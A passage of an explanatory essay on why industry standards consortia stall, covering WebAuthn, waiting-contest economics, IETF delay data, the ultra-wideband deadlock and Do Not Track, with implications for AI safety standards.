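# Why industry standards consortia stall, and what this predicts for AI safety standards

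## What a standards consortium is and how it can fail

A standards consortium is a group of firms or other organisations that write technical specifications together. Members join by choice, usually pay fees and stay independent of one another, and many of them compete. Consortia wrote the specifications that let one web page work in every browser. They have also written many that nobody uses, and some consortium projects end without producing a document. The reasons for these failures now matter for artificial intelligence, because two efforts to set AI standards depend on rivals agreeing. European standards bodies are writing technical standards to go with the European Union's AI Act, and the companies that build frontier AI (the most capable current general-purpose models) are setting up bodies of their own.

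A standard, broadly, is a published technical specification meant for use by many organisations. The official definition is narrower. Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), defines a standard as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" (entry *standard*, 2013), so it is unclear whether the output of many consortia qualifies. Cargill (2011), in *Why Standardization Efforts Fail*, prefers to call that output "specifications". He also thinks the dispute over which kind is legitimate is pointless, since both kinds exist and seem to work, and the broad sense is more useful for asking why efforts fail. Electropedia's entry *consensus* (2013) defines consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned, and adds that it "need not imply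 unanimity". Under that rule, an important member who keeps objecting can often block a standard, but a lone objector who doesn't represent an important interest cannot.

A formal standards organisation is one that governments or national standards institutes recognise, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), founded in 1946. ISO's members are national bodies. In 1985 there were more than 80, of which about 70% were government agencies or created by statute (Updegrove 2005, *Standards, Cycles and Evolution*). The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) is a consortium, which any organisation could join by paying an annual fee of $50,000, or $5,000 for government agencies and non-profits (Vincent and Camp 1999, *Setting Standards*). A self-regulatory organisation goes further than either by making and enforcing rules for its own industry, often under a public regulator. The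 Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) does this for American securities brokers, under the Securities and Exchange Commission.

In the United States, the difference between a formal standards body and a looser industry group affects antitrust liability. A 2004 law exempts standards development organisations from "per se" liability, under which a court condemns an agreement without weighing its effects. To qualify, an organisation must have procedures that provide for openness, balance of interests, due process, appeals and consensus (Contreras 2019). When the testing firm NSS sued AMTSO, an industry body that sets standards for testing anti-malware products, AMTSO's member Symantec argued that the law's protection applied. In June 2019 the Department of Justice urged the court not to dismiss the claim on that ground, because whether AMTSO qualified was an open question of fact.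 Updegrove points out that, even where the protection applies, it covers the organisation but not its members.

### One specification from proposal to product

Web Authentication, or WebAuthn, lets people log in to websites with a fingerprint, a phone or a hardware key instead of a password. It started in the FIDO Alliance, a consortium formed in July 2012 because strong login technologies from different makers did not work together. In November 2015, W3C received FIDO's draft and a request to form a working group to finish it (W3C, 2015). The submitters said they "expect, but do not commit" to send people.

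W3C sent its members a draft charter for a Web Authentication Working Group on 18 December. Forty-six commented, nobody objected formally, and the director approved the charter on 8 February 2016, according to *Web Authentication Working Group Charter Approved* (Mercier, 2016). W3C's *Web Authentication Working Group Charter* (2016) listed chairs from Mozilla and Microsoft. It scheduled first drafts by the end of March 2016 and Candidate Recommendation, the stage at which W3C invites everyone to implement a specification, by December. An editor or other participant would propose text, and the members would refine it and normally agree with little voting. If they couldn't agree, the chairs could call a vote and record the objections. Any decision made in a meeting was provisional until people on the mailing list had had between one week and ten working days to object.

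The drafts took longer than planned, as they usually do in bodies that work by consensus. FIDO Alliance (2018) announced the Candidate Recommendation on 10 April 2018, sixteen months later than the charter had scheduled. Representatives of more than 30 member organisations had worked on it. W3C (2019) declared WebAuthn an official web standard on 4 March 2019, after the group had spent three years on work originally chartered for one.

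W3C has since shortened the path. Until 2025, a specification passed through a separate "Proposed Recommendation" stage, where the Advisory Committee, which has one representative per member, reviewed it. Under *Process 2025*, that review takes place at the earlier Candidate Recommendation stage (Daoust, 2025). A finished Recommendation now needs a decision by the working group, approval by W3C's staff and the members' review. These reviews are "technically not votes" (W3C, 2025), since members support or object and W3C must then address any objections.

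When WebAuthn was approved, Windows 10, Android, Chrome, Firefox and Edge already supported it, and Apple had it in a preview of Safari. This was partly deliberate, because the charter required at least two independent implementations of each feature before the specification could advance. The charter also expected the group to write a test suite, and the FIDO Alliance added its own conformance tests and a certification programme. Products have been even further ahead of later versions of the specification. Level 3 became a Recommendation on 25 August 2026, and *WebAuthn Level 3 lets one passkey cover at least five related domains* (PPC Land, 2026) described it as ratifying what browsers had shipped since 2024. By May 2026, FIDO Alliance (2026) estimated that 5 billion passkeys, the consumer name for this kind of login, were in use. The Alliance promotes passkeys and the estimate is its own,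 but WebAuthn would be a success even with a tenth as many.

### Why firms join, and why consortia multiplied

The most obvious reason to join a consortium is compatibility. Cargill writes that a unique telephone, "while cool, is worthless unless it interoperates" with the network, and the same is true of a login method that only one browser supports.

Firms also join to influence the standard. A firm has a vested interest in having its own proposal chosen over a rival's, because its engineers then have a head start. Patents are another reason to join. Participants in a W3C group commit to grant royalty-free licenses to the patents that the standard needs, while many other bodies ask members to license theirs on "reasonable and non-discriminatory" terms. A firm outside the body has usually made no such commitment and can charge what it likes if the standard uses its patents. A member therefore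 knows what terms other members may demand, and it has a say in the patent rules.

Another reason to join a consortium has been to get an early look at where the technology is going. In 1999 Vincent and Camp found that the International Telecommunication Union kept its drafts behind a password, that the IEEE (the electrical engineers' association) showed working documents only to members, and that W3C did not publish the substance of its technical debates. This motive has weakened at least at W3C, where the WebAuthn group did its technical work in public.

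It is hard to tell how much each reason matters, because the evidence is practitioners' testimony. Updegrove is a lawyer who had helped create more than sixty consortia by 2005. Cargill had spent over 25 years in the field, much of it running standards work for computer companies, and he writes that his account is "experientially, not empirically based". He thinks that "non-rational human beings" make standards, and that professional pride and personal friendship influence the work along with corporate strategy.

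Firms had most of these reasons well before 1987, but until then they took computer standards to ISO, the IEC and their national members. The process was orderly, but in 1988 the average IEC standard took eight years, which Updegrove thinks was tolerable for screw threads. He doubts that impatience, the usual explanation for the move to consortia, mattered much at the start. The early consortia were mostly about operating systems, and the same American hardware makers (IBM, HP, Motorola, Sun and a few others) kept founding or joining them. These companies were worried about Microsoft. A 1984 law had also eased antitrust limits on joint research, which made collaboration among competitors look less risky.

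They also fought each other. After AT&T, which owned the UNIX operating system, agreed to cooperate with Sun in 1987, IBM, HP, DEC and others founded the Open Software Foundation to build their own UNIX. AT&T and Sun responded by forming UNIX International. Updegrove privately called each new client the "Not Microsoft Consortium" because Microsoft was eligible to join every one and never applied. Many early consortia were thus alliances against a competitor, with a shared marketing budget, and had little to do with settling a common problem among everyone it affected. Consortia spread well beyond that dispute. By Cargill's count, 100 or more new ones formed each year for two decades, and by 2011 consortia wrote most specifications in information technology. Many also came to resemble the formal bodies they had bypassed, sometimes slowing down as well.

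### Four ways to stall

A standards effort stalls if its standard comes out late, never comes out, is too weak to matter, or goes unused. ECMA-234, a description of the programming interface of Windows 3.x, came out late, in December 1995, when Microsoft had already begun to deploy Windows 95. Java, Sun's programming language, never became a formal standard because Sun withdrew it from two standards bodies in turn. HTML5, the web-page standard, was weak on video because patent disputes led its working group not to require browsers to support any particular video format. This is a mild case, as the rest of HTML5 did well. The Open Systems Interconnection (OSI) standards were finished but lost the market to TCP/IP, the protocols on which the internet now runs.

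OSI shows that a standard can be published and still fail. ISO, the IEC and the telecommunications union worked on it for nearly ten years. Several governments, including the US government, mandated it, and many large computer companies made it a major focus of development. But it was complex and took great expertise to implement. When the first products shipped, reference implementations (working examples for engineers to copy) and test suites were lacking, and the products had severe trouble connecting to each other. W3C guards against this problem by requiring two independent implementations of each WebAuthn feature. WebAuthn also shows that a late standard can still succeed if nothing better arrives first.

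### Where efforts break down

Cargill classifies failures by when they occur in the making of a standard, which he divides into five stages. In pre-conceptualisation, someone has an idea and decides whether to share it. In conceptualisation, the idea's backers choose or found an organisation to host it. The remaining stages are discussion, writing and implementation, in that order.

Some efforts fail before they have a committee, usually because nobody else is interested. Cargill once saw one fail for a more unusual reason. A product manager at a European multinational had plenty of interested partners until they saw her business plan, which listed each prospective member's market share and explained how the consortium would help increase it. Fearing antitrust suits, they all formally refused to discuss the matter further.

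Other groups form and then discover that their members had different purposes in mind. Motorola formed 88open to promote its 88000 processor and launched it early because Sun had announced a rival consortium. At the opening press conference, the partners disagreed on stage about the group's purpose. Groups can also deadlock over terms at this stage, and Java is the main example. Sun took the language to the joint committee of ISO and the IEC but withdrew over the procedures for maintaining the standard. It then went to Ecma International, a computer-industry standards body, and withdrew over intellectual property.

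The usual problem while a standard is being discussed and written is feature creep. A firm offers its support if the draft adds one small feature that the firm's product already has. After ten such bargains, the specification is bloated or does not work. The IEEE had a similar problem with local networks, when three powerful suppliers each wanted their own technology to be the single standard. Gary Robinson of DEC resolved it by pressing for a separate committee for each technology. Sometimes a company that would lose from the standard sabotages it by proposing sensible-sounding additions, such as more tests or support for more languages, and uses the delay to build a competing product.

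Problems can also arise after a standard is published. The market may ignore it, or may adopt versions that do not work together because the text was vague or a vendor deliberately added private extensions. If the standard is very successful, patent holders can use it to charge everyone else royalties. Chinese DVD makers complained of royalties of up to $15 a player. Cargill hesitates to call this a failure because, until recently, the industry regarded it as a sign of success.

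Cargill's larger claim is that failure depends on who is judging. Sun's abandoned attempts to standardise Java gave Sun about three years, from 1997 to 2000, in which the installed base grew from 5 million lines of code to over 500 million, according to claims that Cargill calls suspect. Competitors held back while a Java standard seemed to be on its way, and Microsoft introduced its rival language C# only once Sun had quit for good. Similarly, few people use OpenDocument, Sun's answer to Microsoft's file formats, but it pushed Microsoft into submitting its own format for standardisation. Cargill concludes that the only true failure is a standard with no impact on the market.

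That is too generous. By his test, a committee that one member used to cause delay has succeeded. "Stall" is a blunter word and refers only to what became of the standard. He was also once Sun's director of corporate standards, so he is well informed about Sun's motives but hardly neutral. Still, his cases show that a stall often suits one of the participants.

Nearly all of these cases concern interface standards, which Electropedia's entry *interface standard* (2013) describes as covering the "compatibility of products or systems at their points of interconnection". Each firm therefore gains when others adopt them. A safety requirement limits harm, often to outsiders, at a cost to the firm that follows it, so a firm may do best when its rivals comply and it does not. Most standards are also voluntary. A requirement is binding only if a breach brings a real penalty, such as a fine, expulsion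 or loss of market access. FINRA can enforce its rules by expelling a broker, but W3C cannot penalize a website that keeps using passwords.

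## Why consensus takes so long

*Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2009) cites the IEC's annual report for 1991, which put the average time to develop a standard at 87 months. It adds that most standards bodies still need several years for a significant standard, even though many have introduced "fast track" procedures. Review periods and slow paperwork cause some of the delay. Economists attribute much of the rest to a waiting contest, in which two firms each sponsor a proposal. Both firms would rather have either proposal adopted than have no standard, but each prefers its own, and under a consensus rule neither can win until the other gives in.

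### The waiting contest

Suppose two firms propose competing standards. Each earns *a* if its own proposal wins and *b* if its rival's does, where *a* > *b* > 0. The gap between *a* and *b* is the firm's vested interest. Neither earns anything until they agree, and each discounts future money at a rate *r* per year. They can't compromise or pay each other to concede. Ruling out payments is fairly realistic. Consumers rarely take part in the negotiations, so paying for votes would invite antitrust trouble, and it would also attract weak proposals from firms hoping to be paid to drop them.

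Now take one firm that is deciding whether to give in today or hold out a little longer. Giving in brings *b* at once. Holding out postpones *b*, which costs *rb* per year of waiting. In return, the rival may give in first, and then the firm gets *a* where it would have had *b*. If the rival gives in at a rate of λ per year, holding out is worth λ(*a* − *b*) per year. Were this more than the cost, the firm would certainly wait, and were it less, the firm would concede immediately. Neither can be an equilibrium in which both firms behave alike: if both were certain to wait, each would do better to concede, and if both were about to concede, each would do better to wait a moment. So the gain and the cost must be equal:

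λ(a − b) = rb, which gives λ = rb/(a − b).

Each firm gives in at random at the rate λ = rb/(a − b). Either firm can end the contest by giving in, so the contest ends at the rate 2λ, and the average delay is 1/(2λ), or (a − b)/(2rb).

Let *a* be 100 and *r* be 10% a year. If the loser still gets 80, each firm gives in at a rate of 0.4 per year and the average delay is 1.25 years. If the loser gets only 40, the average delay is 7.5 years. Individual contests vary widely, and in the second case about a quarter would still be running after ten years. Firms concede at random in this model only in the sense that neither knows when the other's management will lose patience.

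On average, a firm gains nothing by holding out. At every moment it is indifferent between waiting and conceding, and conceding on the first day would earn it *b*, so its expected payoff from the whole contest is also *b*. If the loser's payoff *b* is 40 and the winner's is 100, the two firms could share 140 by settling on the first day. Instead they can expect only 80 between them, because delay reduces the total by 60 on average. If they tossed a coin at the start, each could expect 70.

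The delay depends on the ratio of *a* to *b*, so a standard that is worth twice as much to every firm takes no longer to agree on. If the firms are more impatient (a higher *r*), they agree sooner, but each year of waiting reduces their payoffs by more, and their expected payoff is still *b*.

The contest can also end immediately if everyone believes one firm will never give in, because the other firm then has no reason to wait. Farrell and Simcoe suggest IBM may once have held this position in computing, and AT&T in American telecommunications.

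### Committees, markets and coin tosses

*Coordination through Committees and Markets* (Farrell and Saloner, 1988) was the first paper to model a standards committee as a waiting contest, and it compared the committee with leaving the choice to the market. In the market model, firms do not negotiate, and each can commit irrevocably to a technology. They reach a common standard if one firm commits first and the other follows, but their products stay incompatible if both commit to their own technologies at the same time.

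The market was faster, but the committee was more likely to produce a common standard. The committee also did better overall, even after Farrell and Saloner accounted for its slowness. A delay postpones the benefits of compatibility, whereas firms that commit to different standards can lose them altogether. A mixed system, in which firms negotiate but any of them may also go ahead alone, did better than the committee by itself. That may surprise people who regard a member's early product launch as bad faith.

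In the same symmetric model, the committee does better than the market, but an immediate coin toss does better than both, for the reason given in the worked example. Nobody proposes choosing technical standards this way, and the obvious objection is that one proposal may be better than the other.

### When waiting sorts good proposals from bad

In Farrell and Simcoe's model, each firm privately knows the quality of its own proposal. Both firms earn more from a better standard, but the winner earns more than the loser. A firm with a good proposal has more to gain from holding out, so it waits longer. In the symmetric equilibrium, the firm with the worse proposal therefore concedes first and the better proposal wins. On this account, years of meetings let members learn which proposal is better. They could not learn this by asking, since every sponsor would claim that its proposal was excellent.

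In this model, delay rises in proportion to vested interest, which is the winner's extra payoff divided by the loser's payoff. Vested interest is 0.25 when the payoffs are 100 and 80, and 1.5 when they are 100 and 40. The committee finds the better proposal with almost no delay when vested interest is low, but the process becomes very wasteful as it rises. The waste is greatest when both proposals are good, because the firms then wait longest to choose between two options of nearly equal merit.

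Whether picking a proposal at random beats a waiting contest depends on how much the proposals differ in quality and how strong vested interests are. Often it is best to let the contest run for a while and then have a neutral party pick one of the remaining proposals at random. The neutral party doesn't need to know which one is better, because the wait has already removed the weak proposals.

A rough estimate of the timing assumes that quality is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and some maximum, and that the discount rate is still 10%. Under Farrell and Simcoe's formulas, the best time to intervene is then after about a year and a half if the payoffs are 100 to 80, and after just under a year if they are 100 to 40. In the first case, the firms settle eight out of nine contests themselves. In the second, the neutral party has to decide more than half of them, but without it the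 average contest would last 3.4 years.

If a coin toss is held at the best moment, a firm with a weak proposal still concedes when it otherwise would have, even if it knows the toss is coming. It would rather accept its rival's proposal than risk winning with its own. The firms that hold out to the end prefer a coin toss to conceding.

### The slowdown at the Internet's standards body

The best statistical evidence on these delays comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains the Internet's core protocols and publicly archives its work. Twenty-one people attended its first meeting in 1986, and by 2001 its meetings regularly drew more than 2,000, according to *Delay and de jure standardization* (Simcoe, 2006). Most of the early members were academic and government researchers, and a National Science Foundation policy prohibited commercial use of the Internet until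 1991. Companies then joined in large numbers, and the private sector's share of participants rose from about half in 1993 to over 80% by 2001.

In a later paper, *Standard Setting Committees*, Simcoe (2010) used this change to test whether commercial stakes slow a committee down. IETF working groups received 3,521 drafts between January 1993 and December 2003. He followed the 2,601 that were revised at least once until June 2008 and counted the days from the first version to the last. He measured commercial participation as the percentage of email domains on each working group's mailing list, during the year before a draft arrived, that belonged to .com or .net organisations. He calls this the "suit-to-beard" ratio.

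A group full of companies might be slow for other reasons, such as a harder technical problem. To separate these explanations, Simcoe compared two kinds of IETF documents. Those on the "standards track" carry the IETF's endorsement, while those labeled informational or experimental do not. Both kinds go through the same publication process, often in the same working group, so a slow chair or a difficult subject should delay both. But a company has little reason to fight over a document that nobody is expected to follow. If commercial participation lengthens the process only for endorsed documents, conflict over the endorsement is the likely cause.

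Standards-track documents took 774 days on average, and unendorsed documents took 595. As commercial participation rose from 60% to 100%, standards took steadily longer, while the time for unendorsed documents hardly changed. In the main estimate, each additional percentage point of commercial participation added 7.8 days to a standard, relative to the unendorsed documents. Commercial participation rose by about 30 points between 1993 and 2003, which implies that it added nearly eight months to a typical standard.

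Fights over endorsement explain only part of the slowdown. Standards-track drafts submitted in 1993 took 490 days on average, and those submitted in 2001 took 1,002. Each later year of submission added 49 days for standards-track drafts, but it also added 31 days for unendorsed documents, where endorsement was not at stake.

Two further results fit the waiting model. The effect was strongest for applications and transport protocols, where innovation was quickest and a standard was most likely to affect a company's product. It was weak or absent for the lower layers of the network, which the IETF had largely settled before the companies got involved. Drafts with an author from a university or non-profit also took about five months longer, relative to the unendorsed documents. Simcoe's explanation is that such authors have less to trade. A large vendor can give way in one committee in return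 for a favour in another, or license a patent in exchange for a favour, and a professor usually can't.

The study has weak points. Email domains are a crude measure of what a company stood to gain, and Simcoe's other measure, the size of the sponsors' patent holdings, had no clear effect when he compared the two kinds of document. Nobody assigned drafts to a track at random. IETF participants told him that contested standards occasionally turned into unendorsed documents, which would make the true effect larger than his main estimate. When he corrected for this, the figure rose to 12.3 days per point, and when he compared only documents from the same working group, it fell to 5.4. The main estimates also leave out the nearly 40% of drafts that expired or were still pending, though a separate model that includes them gives a result in the same direction. The results cover only one organisation,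 and he does not estimate how much the delays harmed users. Still, comparing two kinds of document from the same committees gives much better evidence than practitioners' complaints that standards bodies have become political.

### The ultra-wideband deadlock

A waiting contest can also end with both sides leaving. Ultra-wideband is a radio technology that sends data very fast over short distances, using low power and a broad range of frequencies. After American regulators opened it to the public in 2002, electronics companies hoped it would replace the cables between computers, cameras and televisions. That December, the IEEE approved a project to standardise it, called 802.15.3a.

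By July 2003, only two proposals for an ultra-wideband standard were left (Malakooty, *Ultra Wideband Technology and the Struggle to Adopt a Standard*, 2006). Intel and Texas Instruments led one camp, which later became part of the WiMedia Alliance. Its design made the signal hop between sub-bands. Motorola led the other camp, later known as the UWB Forum. Its design spread the signal with a code that made it look like background noise.

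The voting rules gave neither side much reason to concede. Members voted until one proposal had at least half of the votes, and that proposal then needed 75% in a confirmation vote. If it failed twice, with a discussion between the two votes, both proposals returned and the cycle restarted. A camp with slightly more than a quarter of the votes could therefore keep the contest going indefinitely, and both camps had far more than that. EE Times' *IEEE 802.15.3a proposal postponed till November* (2003) reported that the Intel camp won by 59% to 41% in September 2003. It usually got around 60%. In July 2004 the Motorola camp came out ahead for once, by 74 votes to 73, but then failed the confirmation vote. A proposal for a common signalling mode, which would have let the two designs work together, split the group 50-50 and went no further.

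By May 2005 compromise had become harder. At a panel that month, Matt Welborn of the Motorola camp offered several ways to put both designs into one standard. *Cairns, Australia Meeting Minutes* (McInnis, 2005) records why the other side refused. Roberto Aiello said that companies which had invested in silicon were less willing to consider "anything that would represent a reset of development", and that more than 16 were already making products to his camp's design. Another panellist argued that a compromise would raise cost and power consumption, and that there should be only one radio design. In the simple model *a* and *b* are fixed, but here every chip a company built made losing more expensive, so delay made further delay more likely.

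On 17 January 2006, in Hawaii, the task group voted by 71 to 4 (95%), with ten abstentions, to recommend withdrawing the project (McInnis 2006, *Waikoloa TG3a Interim Meeting Minutes*). In the previous three years, neither standard had won 75% of the vote. The parent working group agreed to the withdrawal with no votes against. Its chair, Heile (2006), in *withdrawal of the 802.15.3a PAR*, told IEEE staff that the process had been "in total deadlock". He wrote that one alliance had been willing to move forward with a joint proposal, but the other had refused and had enough votes to block it. The members had agreed to "duke it out in the market place". By then both camps had missed their target of having products on sale by the end of 2005.

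The 75% rule made blocking easy, but it can't be the whole explanation. *UWB Derails But Wi-Fi Stays On Track* (Network Computing, 2006) reports that at the same IEEE meeting, the group working on 802.11n, the next generation of Wi-Fi, agreed unanimously on a compromise draft. One possible reason for the difference is that Wi-Fi already had a large market, which a split would have damaged for everyone (in the model, *b* was high), while ultra-wideband had hardly any customers to lose.

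### What shortens the wait

The IEEE's own post-mortem focused on voting rules. Heile told his colleagues that such collisions were becoming more common, and Sherman (2006) replied with a list of suggested reforms in *Proposed action on 802.15.3a PAR withdrawal*. They included cutting the approval threshold to 66%, voting by company instead of by individual member, and automatically splitting a project at a stalemate. The lower threshold would not have been enough to approve an ultra-wideband standard, because the leading proposal usually had about 60%. A split would have produced two standards, an outcome one camp had already rejected.

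Consortia could shorten delays by changing the payoffs, most directly through licensing terms, since a limit on royalties reduces what the winner collects and what the loser pays. In the contest where the winner gets 100 and the loser 40, licensing terms that shift 20 from the winner to the loser make the payoffs 80 and 60. In the model, this cuts the average delay from 7.5 years to 1.7. Faster agreement is therefore a reason to adopt rules like W3C's royalty-free commitment, separate from fairness to users.

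Farrell and Simcoe find that reducing vested interest can make firms try harder to improve their proposals if that interest is strong to begin with. A prize that arrives years late is already a weak incentive, and in their model a firm has less reason to improve its proposal in an uninterrupted waiting contest than before an immediate coin toss. Where vested interest is weak, the standard objection that firms will invent less if they earn less from winning may be right.

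A standards body can also start early, before anyone has built chips. But *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) points out that companies have little incentive to contribute technology until they see a commercial opportunity, so early standards depend on universities and government laboratories. Another option is to standardise only the parts on which members agree, which saves time but leaves out the disputed parts.

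Neutral participants can shorten the contest by breaking ties. A standards body can give users or other disinterested members enough votes to push one proposal over the threshold. This is easier than tossing a coin, which would be awkward in public and might produce a result the losers ignore. Some rules help with this by limiting the votes of interested groups. The American National Standards Institute, for instance, does not let any single interest category make up a majority of the voting body. But neutral participants are hard to recruit. By one estimate that Farrell and Simcoe cite, a medium to large company spends $50,000 a year on salary, travel and fees for each standards body it joins. The firms most willing to pay that are those with a stake in the outcome.

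A deadline helps only if members can't carry on negotiating after it passes. Farrell and Simcoe consider a government agency that will accept an industry consensus until a certain date and then choose for itself, which makes it pointless to wait any longer. If the committee merely closes, its members can start another one and continue where they stopped. The ultra-wideband project's authorisation was due to expire in December 2006, but nobody was ready to choose a design if the committee didn't. Heile mentioned the expiry as one reason to withdraw early.

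Some delay is efficient in Simcoe's model, where proposals improve while the committee talks and members can make concessions to one another. Committees take longer than is efficient only if winning brings private benefits and concessions are costly. Otherwise, they stop at the right time. In earlier drafts of his IETF study, he found that standards that took longer attracted more citations, but unendorsed documents did not show this pattern. The extra time may have improved the standards, or important standards may just take longer to agree and be cited more often. Heile also thought it was probably too early to write an ultra-wideband standard, given the uncertainty about regulation and the market.

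Farrell and Simcoe acknowledge another weakness in the claim that waiting selects the better proposal. It assumes that a firm's willingness to wait depends only on the quality of its proposal. Small firms are often keener than large ones to have a standard, so waiting may favour the large firms' proposals. A company with plenty of other income can outlast a start-up with a better design.

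## How agreement weakens the content of a standard

Rivals can often end a dispute sooner by requiring less of everyone. This lets the committee finish its work, but the standard may require no more than the least willing member would accept. People call this a lowest-common-denominator standard. How weak it is depends on how many members must agree and what happens if they don't.

### Five firms and a testing period

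Suppose five AI companies are writing a standard for how long a new model must be tested before release. Each sees some value in a standard but wants the testing period to be as short as possible, because testing costs money and delays sales. The longest periods they would accept rather than have no standard are 5, 10, 20, 30 and 60 days. The chair wants the strictest standard that can pass.

If all five must agree, the chair can get a standard of 5 days. If four votes are enough, the chair can ignore the most reluctant firm and get 10, and a simple majority gives 20. In general, when *k* votes are needed, the standard equals the *k*-th highest limit. Under unanimity, a new member can never raise the standard. A sixth firm with a limit of 90 days would leave the standard at 5, while one with a limit of 2 days would cut it to 2.

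Consensus lies somewhere between unanimity and a majority vote. The committee may overrule the 5-day firm and settle on 10 days if that firm is a start-up, but it will probably settle on 5 if the firm is the market leader.

Voting rules look less powerful once the firms go home, because those that were outvoted can usually ignore the result.

| Votes needed | Strictest standard that passes | Firms willing to follow it | Total days of testing |
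|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 5 days | 5 | 25 |
| 4 of 5 | 10 days | 4 | 40 |
| 3 of 5 | 20 days | 3 | 60 |

Majority voting still produces more testing overall, as long as the three willing firms keep testing while two rivals release untested models. But the two firms that ignore the standard may be the ones whose models most need testing.

Now suppose that a regulator will impose a 30-day rule on all the firms if they fail to agree. Previously, the 5-day firm could block a 25-day standard, because it preferred having no standard. If it blocked the standard now, it would face a 30-day rule, so it votes for 25. For the same reason, every firm votes for any standard below 30 days, whatever the voting rule. Blocking a 30-day standard would change nothing, because the regulator would impose 30 days anyway. No standard above 30 days passes, because all five firms prefer the regulator's rule.

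The threat of regulation works even if it is uncertain. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that the regulator will act, and each day of testing costs a firm the same amount. If a firm that would otherwise accept at most 5 days rejects a proposal, it faces a 20% risk of having to test for 25 days more than that. This risk is as bad for the firm as 5 extra days for certain, so it will accept up to 10 days, and a committee that requires unanimity can agree on 10 days instead of 5.

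A backstop does not guarantee a strict standard, though. All five firms would also prefer a 1-day standard to the 30-day rule, so if one of them drafted the proposal instead of the chair, they might agree on 1 day. To prevent this, either the regulator must be able to reject a weak agreement, or a committee member who prefers the 30-day rule to a weak standard must have a veto.

### Wording that buys agreement

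Real committees can bargain over wording as well as a number. They can keep a strict-sounding requirement and change the text around it until reluctant members accept it. Many of the examples here come from Do Not Track, a W3C project that ran from 2011 to 2019 and tried to let people tell websites not to track them.

One way to reach agreement is to make features optional, so that the standard includes every camp's preferred design. The OSI network standards did this with the transport protocol, the part of the software that gets a complete message from one computer to another. Telephone administrations, which sold network connections that promised reliable delivery, wanted a simple protocol that relied on the network. Computer makers wanted their machines to check for lost data themselves. The standard ended up with five classes, 0 to 4. Class 0 did almost nothing, while class 4 assumed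 an unreliable network and did much the same job as TCP. Two suppliers could both follow the standard and still build machines with no class in common, which was one reason OSI products had such trouble connecting.

Gordon Bell, a former head of engineering at the computer maker DEC, argued in ACM Queue in 2004 that a committee's goals expand as more companies join it. He preferred three to seven participants. By his account, eight engineers from three companies quickly produced the first Ethernet specification, but other companies then demanded variants, which delayed real products by at least five years. DEC was one of the three companies, so he may be biased against the newcomers. Agreement tends to add options to an interface standard and to make a safety requirement less strict. In both cases, a buyer learns less from knowing that a product conforms.

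A committee can also leave a term undefined. The main Do Not Track draft of June 2013 prohibited advertisers from relying on unique identifiers, such as a numbered cookie that recognises a returning browser, "if alternative solutions are reasonably available". This wording did not win much agreement. Mike Zaneis of the Interactive Advertising Bureau, a trade group, objected that nobody knew what "reasonably available" meant and that his members couldn't commit to a theoretical mechanism. Firms are more comfortable with an undefined term when they expect to interpret it themselves than when they expect someone else to. The AI Act poses the same problem, since it requires "appropriate" levels of accuracy and robustness that its standards are supposed to define.

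In most standards, changing "shall" or "must" to "should" turns a requirement into a recommendation that a firm can decline if it has a reason. Privacy advocates had worried that advertisers would store the detailed browsing records they kept for purposes such as security in their marketing databases. The final text, W3C's *Tracking Compliance and Scope* (2019), does not require separate databases. It says that best practices "SHOULD be in place" to limit access.

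A standard can also require firms to document their practices without restricting those practices. Members of the Do Not Track group could not agree on how long advertisers might keep data. Advertisers wanted years for security, and one of their representatives cited accounting law to justify up to seven. Two privacy advocates proposed allowing two weeks of general use. The final text sets no maximum. It requires companies to publish their retention periods and to keep data no longer than is "proportionate" and "reasonably necessary". A site that disregards the user's signal has to say so and list its reasons in its privacy policy. These duties have some value because a regulator can punish a company that breaks a published promise, but a company can reduce that risk by promising little.

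Finally, members can postpone hard decisions. In 2013 Shane Wiley of Yahoo argued that unique identifiers were best left to "a different discussion". The Do Not Track signal reserves space for future refinements, but W3C's *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)* (2019) notes that nobody has defined any.

### Do Not Track

Consumer groups proposed Do Not Track in 2007, modeling it on the American list that stops telemarketing calls. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, took up the idea in 2010, and browser makers began to build it. A browser with the setting switched on adds "DNT: 1" to each request, and the receiving site is supposed to act on that signal. The working group first met in September 2011 and split its work into two documents, one defining the signal and the other defining how a site should respond.

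Its members included browser makers, privacy groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation, academics, a representative of European data protection authorities, and the Digital Advertising Alliance (DAA), a coalition of advertising trade groups. They disagreed from the start about what "do not track" meant. Many advertisers thought it meant that a user should not see targeted advertisements. Privacy groups and the FTC thought it should also stop companies from collecting most of the data. At a workshop before the group was formed, participants hummed to show which of three definitions of tracking they preferred, and were divided fairly evenly.

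Agreement still looked possible in February 2012, when the DAA promised at a White House event to start work on honouring browser signals and expected to finish within nine months. At the time, the promise put little of advertisers' audience at risk, because few people opted out of tracking. Even by April 2013, fewer than 2 million of more than 300 million Americans had used the DAA's own opt-out. But in August 2012 Microsoft decided to switch the signal on by default in Internet Explorer, which had more than half the desktop market. Few users change a default, so advertisers faced losing a large part of their audience. *The Promise and Shortcomings of Privacy Multistakeholder Policymaking* (2014), by Omer Tene and Trevor Hughes, who run a privacy professionals' association, draws on interviews with six people involved in this and similar negotiations, all of whom pointed to Microsoft's decision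 as a turning point.

Zaneis told the group in July 2013 that 20–25% of his members' users were sending the signal and that he expected nearly 50% soon. He said that treating it as an opt-out was "no longer tenable". Others questioned the forecast, and a Mozilla representative asked for published evidence. In terms of the five-firm example, the advertisers' limit had dropped sharply because the same rule would now cost them much more.

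The June draft defined tracking as keeping or using data after a page had loaded if the data could be linked to a particular user or device, with listed exceptions. The DAA and its allies then proposed a definition that covered only the addresses of the pages or sites a person had visited across unaffiliated websites. A company could therefore read the addresses, turn them into scores and delete them. Wiley gave the example of a cookie numbered 1234 with a score of 4 for off-road vehicles and 14 for buying flowers. The company could go on using those scores to target advertisements at someone who had switched on Do Not Track. A shop could also show visitors advertisements on other sites for what they had looked at, because that involved data from only one site.

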